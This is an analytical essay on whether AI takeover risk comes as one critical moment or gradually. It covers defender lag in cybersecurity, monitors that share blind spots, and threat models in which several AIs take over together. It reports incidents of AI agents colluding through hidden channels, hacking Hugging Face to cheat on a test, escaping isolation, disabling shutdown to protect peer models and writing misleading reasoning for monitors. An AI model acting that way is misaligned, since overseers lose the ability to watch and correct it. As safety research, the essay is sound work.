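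In other cases the lead never reaches 5. If the doubling time stays at four months and the lag at six, the lead is still 2.8 after twenty doublings, when AI is a million times more capable. The lead also stays at 2.8 if the doubling time shrinks and AI shortens the lag in proportion. If progress speeds up and then levels off, the lead stays under 5 with a six-month lag as long as the doubling time never falls below 2.6 months.

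Gradualists therefore need AI to speed up defence about as much as it speeds up AI research. This is harder if people do most of the slow work. Suppose that finding a flaw and writing the repair takes one month of the six-month lag, and testing, approving and installing the repair takes the other five. If AI makes the first step instant but the doubling time has fallen to two months, the lag is five months and the lead is 5.7. To get the lead below 5, defenders would have to shorten the testing, approval and installation as well.

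The formula is only an illustration. A doubling time of four months is close to AISI's February estimate for hacking tasks, but nobody has measured a critical lead, and it probably differs between breaking into a bank and starting a pandemic. The formula also assumes that danger depends only on the attacker's capabilities relative to the defender's. If some attack would succeed against any defender, an AI only has to become good enough to carry it out, and keeping up with the frontier does not help the defender. Cybersecurity is the best place to test the formula's other assumptions, because both attackers and defenders already use AI there.

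### How long attackers wait for the best models

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model for hacking in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it was about as good as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. In the summer AISI had put the gap at four to seven months for two earlier models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures do not show whether the gap has started to grow again.

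This gap favours defenders. AISI describes it as preparation time for those with access to the best closed systems. If criminals must wait G months for an open model, their lead over defenders is 2^((L − G)/T), where L is the number of months defenders need to turn a new capability into working protection and T is the number of months capability takes to double. If criminals wait six months, defenders who need only four are ahead, and faster progress puts them further ahead. Defenders who need eight months are behind by a factor of 1.4 if capability doubles every four months, and by a factor of 2 if it doubles every two.

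A frontier model can misbehave before anyone publishes its weights. For such a model G is zero, so nothing offsets the defenders' lag. Several of the models that broke into real systems in 2026 were running in their own developers' tests. Evidence about criminals can therefore make the defenders' position look better than it would be against the newest AI itself.

G is uncertain even in the case of criminals. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI thinks its own setup slightly underestimates what open models can do, which would make the real gap a little smaller than it measured. Some attackers avoid waiting for open models to catch up by buying access to closed models from illegal resellers.

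Older capabilities also get cheaper. AISI estimates that a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. Cheaper models help defenders too, since a small company can afford to have one check all its software. But criminals are more likely than defenders to use a model's full abilities. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

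Developers cannot take back an open model once people have copied it. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

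### The attacks of autumn 2026

For several months after that warning, the expected wave of attacks did not arrive. Software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, but in September *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported no comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts had not seen attackers exploit flaws as fast as new ones were being discovered. Three weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The statements concern different things, but they suggest that even a national agency may need a couple of months to recognise a change already under way.

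The attackers were using programs that let AI models carry out attacks with little supervision. Security professionals originally designed such programs to test their own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, names Artex as the most prominent of these programs and reports that someone used it to break into the European Commission in October.

The NCSC's account of these attacks supports the gradualists in one important respect, because existing protections still worked where organisations had applied them, even though attackers had gained access to much better AI. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that none of the weaknesses was new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but their programs were noisy and easy to detect.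 The NCSC thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Many organisations had not applied these defences, and some had gone years without consequences because attackers had limited time. Cheap AI has removed that protection. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten access key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI can now find in minutes. It also warned that later programs may be harder to detect.

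These attacks are only a mild test of the gradualist reply. The attackers used models some months behind the frontier, and the organisations they attacked could call for help and restore their systems afterwards. The attacks show that ordinary security can hold against somewhat older AI, but not that it would hold against the newest models.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI has shortened the first part of the defender lag. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in October programmers fixed more than a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Large software companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. The head of the NCSC said that AI was helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever.

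AI that finds software flaws could favour defenders in the long run, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. Suppose a program contains 10,000 flaws that AI can find, its developers repair 1,000 a month, and new code adds 200 a month. The developers would remove nearly all of them in about a year. But a better model may find another 10,000 that the earlier one missed, so the developers stay safe only if they get that model before an attacker does.

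A repair can even help attackers in the short run. The developers of the Firefox web browser publish some security fixes in its source code before the corrected version reaches users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use these fixes to work out how to attack the old version. It produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, and a victim had to click only once. An attacker with an older model can therefore use a flaw that the defenders found with a better one. The important delay here is between publishing a fix and delivering it, and developers could shorten it without any progress in AI.

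Other delays come from the nature of defensive work. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An AI attacking a computer can check whether it has got in and keep trying until it succeeds. Defence often has no such clear sign of success. An AI defender also works on the live system it protects, where a bad repair can shut down a business as thoroughly as an attack.

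A person therefore has to weigh each important action and take responsibility for it, which limits defence to human speed. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports of new threats, and judging other uses partly by whether people could reverse the result. The British government plans to go further with Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon says organisations cannot yet rely on automated defence.

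His argument is strong for a hospital, where an hour without computers can endanger patients, but weaker for a software company that can first test a repair on a copy of its system. Defenders can also let an AI act sooner if they build systems that recover quickly from a bad repair. Still, if AI progress accelerates while hospitals keep approving changes at the same pace, the newest systems' lead over the hospitals' defences will grow as the formula describes.

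### Replacing the internet's cryptography

The most favourable case for defenders so far became public in early December 2026. The US government referred to it in an announcement on 2 December, and Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave their own account three days later. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The weaknesses were as old as the methods. The companies told the US government before the public, restricted access to the findings and did not disclose how they had made them. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat.

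A replacement was also available. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, had developed new standards out of concern that future quantum computers would break the older methods. These standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Without that earlier concern, defenders would have had to invent, test and agree on a replacement, which could have taken years.

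Even with all these advantages, the change is slow. The agency published the first of its new standards in August 2024. More than two years later, Anthropic and OpenAI still expected to need several more years to move their own systems to the new standards. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Two rich companies that know exactly what is wrong may therefore need almost seven months from the announcement. If AI capability doubles every four months, it will more than triple in that time. Most organisations have less money, less expertise and older equipment.

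The new date also shows that a lag can shrink when people have a good reason to hurry. Once the companies had evidence of a weakness, they cut a plan of several years to months. This is evidence against the pessimistic assumption that institutions always move at their ordinary speed, although a company can change its own plans much more easily than a government can change everyone else's.

Secrecy may not protect the slower organisations for long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could, and every other laboratory now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Some of the damage might also be irreversible. If the weaknesses let someone read encrypted messages, the new standards will protect future messages but not the ones an attacker has already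 recorded.

The discovery also shows a limit of MacAskill's chain. If defenders had used the previous generation of AI to repair every flaw it could find, they would still have had these weaknesses, because it took a newer model to find them. Defenders were safe in this case because the newer models were working for them, not because the older models had prepared the world. Developers of a model that might turn against people would need either an older model that could find the same weaknesses given more time, or some way to be sure that the new model reported everything it found.

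### One way in, and many chances to get caught

Security experts often say that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. If a company has 200 computers connected to the internet and each has a 1% chance of missing an important security update, there is an 87% chance that at least one is vulnerable. An AI that checks every computer will find it.

After getting in, an intruder usually still has to take several steps to reach anything valuable. If it needs ten more steps, and each has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, it has only an 11% chance of finishing unnoticed. Defenders need only one alarm that someone acts on, so they have the advantage as long as attacks are likely to set off alarms. An AI that reduced the risk at each step to 2% would finish unnoticed 82% of the time.

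Defenders may also have far more computing power. An AI that escaped from its developer would have to steal or rent chips, while the companies and governments trying to stop it would have most of the world's supply. They could use some of it to make up for having an older model. Suppose the newest model finds a certain flaw in 20% of its searches and the previous one in 5%. Five searches by the older model are about as good as one by the newer, and twenty give a 64% chance of finding the flaw. But if the older model has no chance of finding it, more searches don't help. So extra computing power makes up for a small gap in ability much better than for a large one.

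First access could matter even more than computing power. Companies can test a model for months before releasing it and use what they learn to repair other people's software. They lose this advantage if the model escapes during the tests, or if they rush to release it before anyone has installed the repairs.

AISI's simulated attacks do not yet show how these advantages would balance out, because no team of people or AI agents was actively defending the networks. A more direct test would have GPT-5.6 Sol defend a network against GPT-6 Astra. Researchers could vary the older model's time and computing power to see how much of each it needed to defend the network successfully. The result would apply only to computer networks, but it would replace the invented critical lead of 5 with a measured one.

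### Making failures survivable

People can also prepare for defences to fail by building resilience, which is a society's ability to absorb a failure and recover from it. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is more resilient to hacking, whether or not it has installed the latest security updates. In the lag formula, resilience raises the critical lead. If the critical lead rose from 5 to 10, people could withstand a doubling time of two months with a six-month lag. The lead would reach 10 only if the doubling time fell to about 1.8 months.

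An advantage of resilience is that people do not have to predict which weakness an AI will find. A company that keeps offline copies of its files can recover them whether the intruder used a stolen password or broke the encryption. The company also does not need help from an AI that it may not trust.

If organisations are slow to connect AI to power stations and payment systems, an AI has fewer ways to do harm through the access people give it. But slow organisations also leave old flaws unfixed, which an AI could use to break in. In the autumn of 2026, attackers took up new tools within months, while many of their victims had not yet taken precautions that experts had recommended for years. Slow adoption protects people best if organisations improve security quickly and change everything else slowly, but few work that way.

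Most resilience also depends on someone still being in charge of the recovery. Offline backups are of little use to a company that has lost control of its building, its electricity and every computer it could restore them to. The most valuable preparations against a takeover let people act without the systems an AI might control, such as power stations that staff can run by hand and telephone lines that do not depend on the internet. Governments can test these now by switching off the automatic systems for a day and timing how long staff take to manage without them.

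## Would the critical point belong to one system or many, and would it come once?

A group of AI systems could reach the critical point together even if no single system did, and people might have to get past it many times. Both possibilities matter to the gradualist reply because it relies on other AI systems for much of the defence. Adding more of those systems gives little protection if they would join an attack or fail at the same moment as the system they are watching.

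### Who could take over

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage that AI systems could gain. He ties the critical try to the moment when they first gain such an advantage, because from then on people's survival depends on what the systems choose to do rather than on what they can do.

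| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without other AI agents' help | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent | That agent tries |
| Coordination | A set of agents that are able to work together | Harder to avoid, because people will probably need some agents to restrain others | All of them try, and they coordinate |
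| Short-term correlation | A set of agents that all seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication does not prevent it | All of them choose to seek power within that period |
| Long-term correlation | A set of agents that do the same over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case | All of them choose to seek power at some time in the longer period |

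The table depends on what counts as one agent. Carlsmith treats copies of an AI as a single agent if they share a history and want the same outcome in the world. A thousand copies would be a thousand agents if each wanted only to keep itself running. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares define one agent more loosely, as any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself. They consider it a "hard call" whether one AI will dominate or several will coexist.

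No human today could take over the world without other people's cooperation, and Carlsmith wants the same to be true of every AI system. Keeping defenders close to the frontier, as in the lag model, is one way to do this. He adds that relying on a system's weakness is a critical try of its own. If a developer releases a model because it thinks the model cannot break out, and a breakout would be fatal, the developer has to be right about the model's abilities.

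Preventing the unilateral kind can also create the coordination kind. A bank may need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, and a country may need AI weapons to face another country's. If only agents B, C and D can stop agent A, then A cannot take over alone, but all four together might be stronger than everyone else. Carlsmith points out that they might still be unable to coordinate, since they might have no private way to communicate. People could also depend less on AI agents by using tools whose properties they can verify, or AI systems that do not act on their own. But he thinks that if AI development continues unabated, some group of agents will probably gain a coordination advantage eventually.

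In his example of correlation, the agents need no contact with each other. Agent A escapes from its developer and copies itself onto servers in one country, and agent B later does the same in another without knowing about A. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with A before B begins, but if they are a few days apart, people have to deal with both at once. A war or a natural disaster could prompt many agents to act in the same week by making success more likely for all of them. One agent's visible attempt could also prompt others to act that week, if they hoped to share in the gains or expected people to tighten security afterwards.

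Barak concedes that many deeply integrated models could all turn malicious at once, a catastrophe that would require a coordination advantage or a short-term correlation advantage. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about whether systems could be in such a position than about how likely they are to use it. Barak expects that researchers will be able to measure any collusion between systems and track it over time.

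One reader of Carlsmith's post thought the classification left out the most likely route, in which people lose control before any AI or group of AIs could take it. Organisations that let AI make decisions without waiting for human approval might outcompete the ones that wait.

### When more systems make people safer

*The Polarity Problem* makes the case for having many systems. If there is only one superintelligence and it has a 10% chance of being aligned, people have roughly a 10% chance of a safe outcome. If there are many and a tenth of them are aligned, people at least have some powerful advocates. People might also find allies among the unaligned systems, as small states do in international politics.

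The argument depends on whether alignment varies from one system to the next. Suppose there are ten systems, each has a 10% chance of being aligned, and one aligned system would be enough to protect people. If the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one system is aligned. If all ten developers use the same method, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance is only 10%. The assumption that one aligned system is enough may also be wrong if the other nine act together.

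*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses a more political version of this hope, from the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*. The book predicts that a variety of AIs will provide checks and balances like those in the US constitution. Yudkowsky worries that the AIs could scrupulously respect one another's rights and still treat people as an unchecked government would.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

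Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

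*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar ability from other developers. This is a problem for any plan to have the best available models supervise one another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders marked mistakes they shared as correct, so they overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own developer.

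The reasons for the overlap are less certain. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests that developers train on much of the same internet text, use similar human feedback to make models helpful, and nearly all build on the same kind of network. He had older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That number overstates how alike the models are. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast, so a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who picked random numbers between 40% and 60% would have almost perfectly correlated errors on a balanced set of questions.

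None of these studies measured motives, and two models that get the same point of law wrong need not both seek power. The studies are more relevant to the models meant to catch a power-seeking one. Suppose five monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, all five miss one dangerous action in 100,000. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, all five miss 5% of dangerous actions, and a sixth monitor with the same blind spot would hardly help. A company choosing monitors should therefore measure how much their mistakes overlap instead of assuming that different brands make independent mistakes.

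Models can also act alike without communicating. In the minority game, each player picks one of two options and wins if most players picked the other. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) had 11 AI agents play it, some running a stronger Gemini model and the rest a weaker one. A single strong agent had a small advantage, but six strong agents did worse than the five weak ones, apparently because they reasoned alike and crowded onto the same side. This was a small pilot, with at most three runs of each arrangement. If the result holds more widely, it shows how agents running the same model could choose the same moment to act without planning to.

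### Would AI systems side with people or with one another?

An AI monitor that notices the danger must also report it, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that sufficiently clever AIs would not. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* imagines a few children governing a city of sociopaths by rewarding anyone who informs on a plot. This works only until the sociopaths realise that they can take the treasure chest that pays for the rewards. The supplement also suggests that AIs might inspect one another's minds and so make agreements that they know everyone will keep. People could not take part, because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one.

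That ability may never exist, and AI systems with different goals would have reasons to betray one another. An AI that expects little from a takeover by its rivals might do better to help people prevent one. The story also assumes that all the AIs are sociopaths. If some of them are aligned, or merely prefer a reliable reward to a risky share of the chest, a plot becomes harder to keep secret as it grows.

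Experiments give this worry some support. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. Researchers told each model about its past dealings with another model but did not ask it to protect that model. All eight sometimes did so anyway, for example by disabling a shutdown process or trying to copy the other model's weights (the numbers that make it work). They protected even models they recognised as uncooperative, though less often. Fortune (2026) reported the researchers' possible explanations, which included patterns learned from human writing and a general reluctance to harm other agents. A monitor that protected a dangerous system out of such reluctance would be as useless as one that shared the system's aims.

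Other results are mixed. *Colosseum* (2026) gave agents working on a joint task a secret channel, and most of the models tended to collude. However, they often planned collusion in their messages and then did not carry it out. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered competing agents an optional tool that gave them a secret and plainly unfair advantage. Models that recognised the tool was harmful did not always refuse it.

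The most important evidence comes from an accident at OpenAI. In May 2026, an agent in training left a note in a shared software store asking others for a missing file. OpenAI had intended many of these agents to work separately, but they turned the store into a message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking a very difficult hacking test in July used such a board to share discoveries and divide up the work, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported METR's finding that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

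The incident gives reason to doubt that cutting off communication would prevent coordination, which Carlsmith hoped might work for AIs that are only somewhat superhuman. OpenAI unknowingly erased the first message board in early July when it rebuilt the store. By 8 July the agents had made another by hiding messages in folder names. OpenAI believes they learned to do this partly from training in which it had allowed agents to work together.

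The agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to take over, and they cooperated imperfectly. Some waited when another agent asked them to, while others ignored requests to pause and got in one another's way. Most of the activity came from one internal model, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also reproduced one of the attacks, so the incident is stronger evidence about copies of a model than about rival companies' systems. It also supports Barak's expectation that collusion will show up early, since people discovered it while the agents were still far from being able to take over.

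### One critical try or a series?

Even if people get through the first critical try, developers may then build something more capable. A commenter under Barak's review wrote that "you can only lose once in a repeated game". Suppose a company aligns one superintelligence and a year later has to align a smarter one. It would have had time to improve its methods, but its earlier success would not save anyone if the new system failed.

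Carlsmith likewise expects that more critical tries could follow the first, and that people may not know when one is happening. There may not even be a clear first one, because takeover attempts succeed with some probability, and each new system might be more likely than the last to succeed if it tried.

Let pᵢ be the chance that generation i causes an irreversible catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n generations is

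survival = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With a constant risk of 2% per generation, people have a 67% chance of surviving 20 generations, and the chance keeps falling towards zero. If the risk starts at 10% but halves each generation, the chance of survival levels off at about 81%. The table also includes a case in which the risk falls more slowly, from 10% to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on.

| Generations | Constant 2% | 10%, halving each time | 10% divided by the generation's number |
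|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 82% | 81% | 74% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| 100 | 13% | 81% | 59% |

In the last column, the risk falls at every generation, but the chance of survival never levels off because the risks still add up without limit. It levels off only if the risks shrink fast enough that their total stays finite, or if people stop building more dangerous systems. The chance of survival also depends on the number of developers. If each system carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 20 generations is 67% when one company releases a system in each generation, and 30% when three companies do.

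Gradualists have a reason to expect the risk to fall quickly, which is that people could learn from failed takeover attempts. A 2% risk of takeover might consist of a 10% chance that a system attempts one and a 20% chance that the attempt succeeds. A failed attempt would then be four times as likely as a successful one. But if the system waited until it had a 95% chance of success, the same 2% risk would come with almost no chance of a failed attempt.

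The multiplication also assumes that getting through one generation safely doesn't change the risk from the next. This could easily be wrong, because successive systems share many designers, methods and data. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the standard alignment method has a basic flaw, which gives every generation a 20% risk, and a 90% chance that the method is sound and the risk is zero. Someone who doesn't know which is true would put the risk for any given generation at 2%, as before. But the chance of surviving all 20 is now 90% instead of 67%, because the danger is concentrated in the cases where the method is flawed. After ten safe generations, the estimated risk for the next one falls to about 0.2%. One reason to take this possibility seriously, which Carlsmith gives, is that scheming may not arise under present training methods, in which case developers would be safe without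 having solved anything.

That reassurance depends on a flaw showing itself at a steady rate. Another commenter under Barak's review expected a misaligned model to hide its aims and pass them on to its successors, for instance through the text it writes to train them. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of acquiring hidden aims, every later generation inherits them, and only the twentieth is capable of a takeover. If a system with such aims would then certainly succeed, the chance of survival is again 67%, but the whole 33% risk falls on the last generation. People would have learned nothing about the risk from the nineteen safe generations before it. Developers could weaken the inheritance by keeping some training data and some safety tests free of earlier models' work, though this becomes harder as AI does more of the research.

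## How large are the steps between model generations, and what do unreleased models hide?

In 2026 the steps between successive AI models ranged from barely measurable to very large, and most of them don't show up in a smooth chart of the whole industry. Companies also use models they have not released, and outsiders learn about these late and incompletely. An AI could therefore reach the critical point inside a company while the public was still using a weaker predecessor.

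### What an industry chart leaves out

Charts of AI progress usually plot each model's score against its release date and draw a curve through the points. The curve between two points does not describe any model, so nobody ever used an AI at those intermediate levels.

The curve also combines companies. On 30 September 2026 Google DeepMind launched Gemini 4 Argon, its first large model in over seven months. The model scored 53 on an index that combines several tests, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Google's previous large model had scored 30. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already had 53, so Google's 23-point step did not raise the industry's best score.

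Staggered releases make the steps between one company's models larger than the steps in the industry's best model, even when every company progresses at the same rate. Suppose three companies each release a model every six months, with releases two months apart, and capability doubles every four months. Each release then improves on the industry's previous best model by a factor of about 1.4, and on the same company's previous model by a factor of about 2.8. A company can study its rivals' products, but it knows most about how its own models behaved before the change.

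An index can also hide steps in particular skills. On Terminal Bench 4, which tests how well AI agents carry out command-line tasks, Argon scored 57%, compared with 4% for Google's previous large model. Accuracy on a test of factual knowledge fell by five percentage points. Since a takeover would require particular abilities, the 53-point jump could matter more than the change in the average.

### Release intervals and step sizes

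If capability doubles every T months and a company releases a model g months after its last one, a model that is on trend is better than its predecessor by a factor of

step = 2^(g/T)

With a doubling time of four months, an eight-month gap between models gives a fourfold step, and a one-month gap gives a 1.19-fold step. Google's releases in autumn 2026 show that the interval alone predicts the size of the step poorly.

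| New model and the one before it | Gap | Step if on trend | Change in index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, after Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Over 7 months | At least 3.4 | +23 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, after Argon | 4 weeks | 1.17 | +9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, after Carbon | 3 weeks | 1.13 | +1 |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Carbon scored nine points higher on its index than Argon, which came out only four weeks earlier. That is about three times the average monthly gain over the previous seven months. The comparison is rough, because the index changed the day before Carbon's launch, and Argon scored 53 on the old version but 50 on the new one. Index points also don't measure doublings of capability, so a nine-point gain might reflect a small improvement on many questions that Argon had almost answered correctly.

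Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Its one-point gain over Carbon came from a higher effort setting, which lets the model work longer on each task. At the same setting as Carbon, Neon only matched its score, but at less than half the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). For some purposes, a lower price is also a step in capability, since the same budget pays for more than twice as many attempts.

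Release dates show when the public got each model, not when the capability first existed or how long the model took to train. In September OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, so its developers must have been working on the second model before they released the first.

The size of the steps affects how much warning people get. A commenter under Barak's review pointed out that models arrive in discrete steps even though training is continuous, so a new model might skip the range in which a takeover attempt could easily fail. Suppose an AI's chance of success rises from 10% to 90% as its capability triples. If each model is 1.19 times as capable as the last, about six successive models would fall within that range, and people might see one of them try and fail. If each model is four times as capable as the last, there is about a one in five chance that no model would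 fall within it.

### Where a step can happen

Developers may first see a new capability in a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Staff may then use the finished model for months before any customer does.

| Stage | What can change abruptly | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | What the model can do | OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August |
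| Checkpoint | What the developers know about it | Developers test a saved copy and find a new skill |
| Staff use | Which systems the model can reach | Anthropic's staff used an unreleased model heavily |
| Restricted access | Which outsiders can use it | Google first offered Argon and Carbon to selected users |
| Public release | How many people use it, and for what | Google opened Neon to everyone at launch |

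One model can be at two of these stages at once. In September OpenAI announced a broad release of GPT-6 Astra but initially limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A step can also look larger to people without access to the models in between. Someone who had to wait for Neon would have received the improvements of Argon, Carbon and Neon at once.

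Delays merge steps in the same way. On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Customers without access to the intermediate model went straight from 6 to 6.2, while the developers could study all three.

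### What is known about unreleased models

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave the clearest official description of an unreleased model, which it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The model was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic had no plans to release it and told Axios that it routinely trained exploratory models of this kind.

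Anthropic was also less confident than before about how capable the model was, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements. Outsiders therefore knew that a step had occurred and roughly how it compared with an earlier one, but they had no numerical measure of its size.

By November the reported gap was wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

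The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. People worried about a model may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. But there is public evidence of what unreleased models can do. One helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, another helped OpenAI produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, and unreleased OpenAI models did most of the work in the attack on Hugging Face. This is strong evidence of exceptional skill in mathematics and hacking, but much weaker evidence about the other abilities a takeover would need. Mills reports that no internal model yet far surpasses people in virtually every field.

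Mills's sources also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading reasoning for their monitors. If so, the companies may be unsure about their own models for the same reason outsiders are, since both rely partly on what a model reveals.

The companies did not deny having stronger models. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

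### OpenAI's pauses and reviews

OpenAI once treated release as the main point at which to require safeguards, but the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* already made an exception for the most dangerous models. If a model reaches the level the framework calls Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In August 2026, the company determined that Astra might have reached this level in hacking.

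On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold while researchers did smaller runs to look for problems. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

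A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent doing a search task in training found a gap in its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection.

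By November OpenAI also had a central system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If staff again needed two hours to give the order, that speed would hardly matter. OpenAI's August rules addressed that delay by telling staff to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet think alignment alone can prevent harm. It also has groups of its strongest models try to break out of containment.

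OpenAI describes letting its staff use a model as a large change in risk. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. It is no longer in research containment, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. The model's capability (C in the earlier notation) may not have changed that day, but the skill it needs to do serious damage (D) has fallen abruptly.

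These reviews happen at better times than a single check before release. Their main weakness is that OpenAI sets the standard, carries out the review and stands to lose from a delay. Its internal safety advisory group may examine the decisions, and a board committee oversees them, but people outside the company cannot see how close a model came to failing.

### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators normally study public models, so their tests cannot reveal a step in capability between a company's public and unreleased models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) based METR's November update on public models and found that even these models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

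Over 11 weeks between August and October, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal performance data on released and unreleased models and information on its staffing and computing power. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the evaluators still did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

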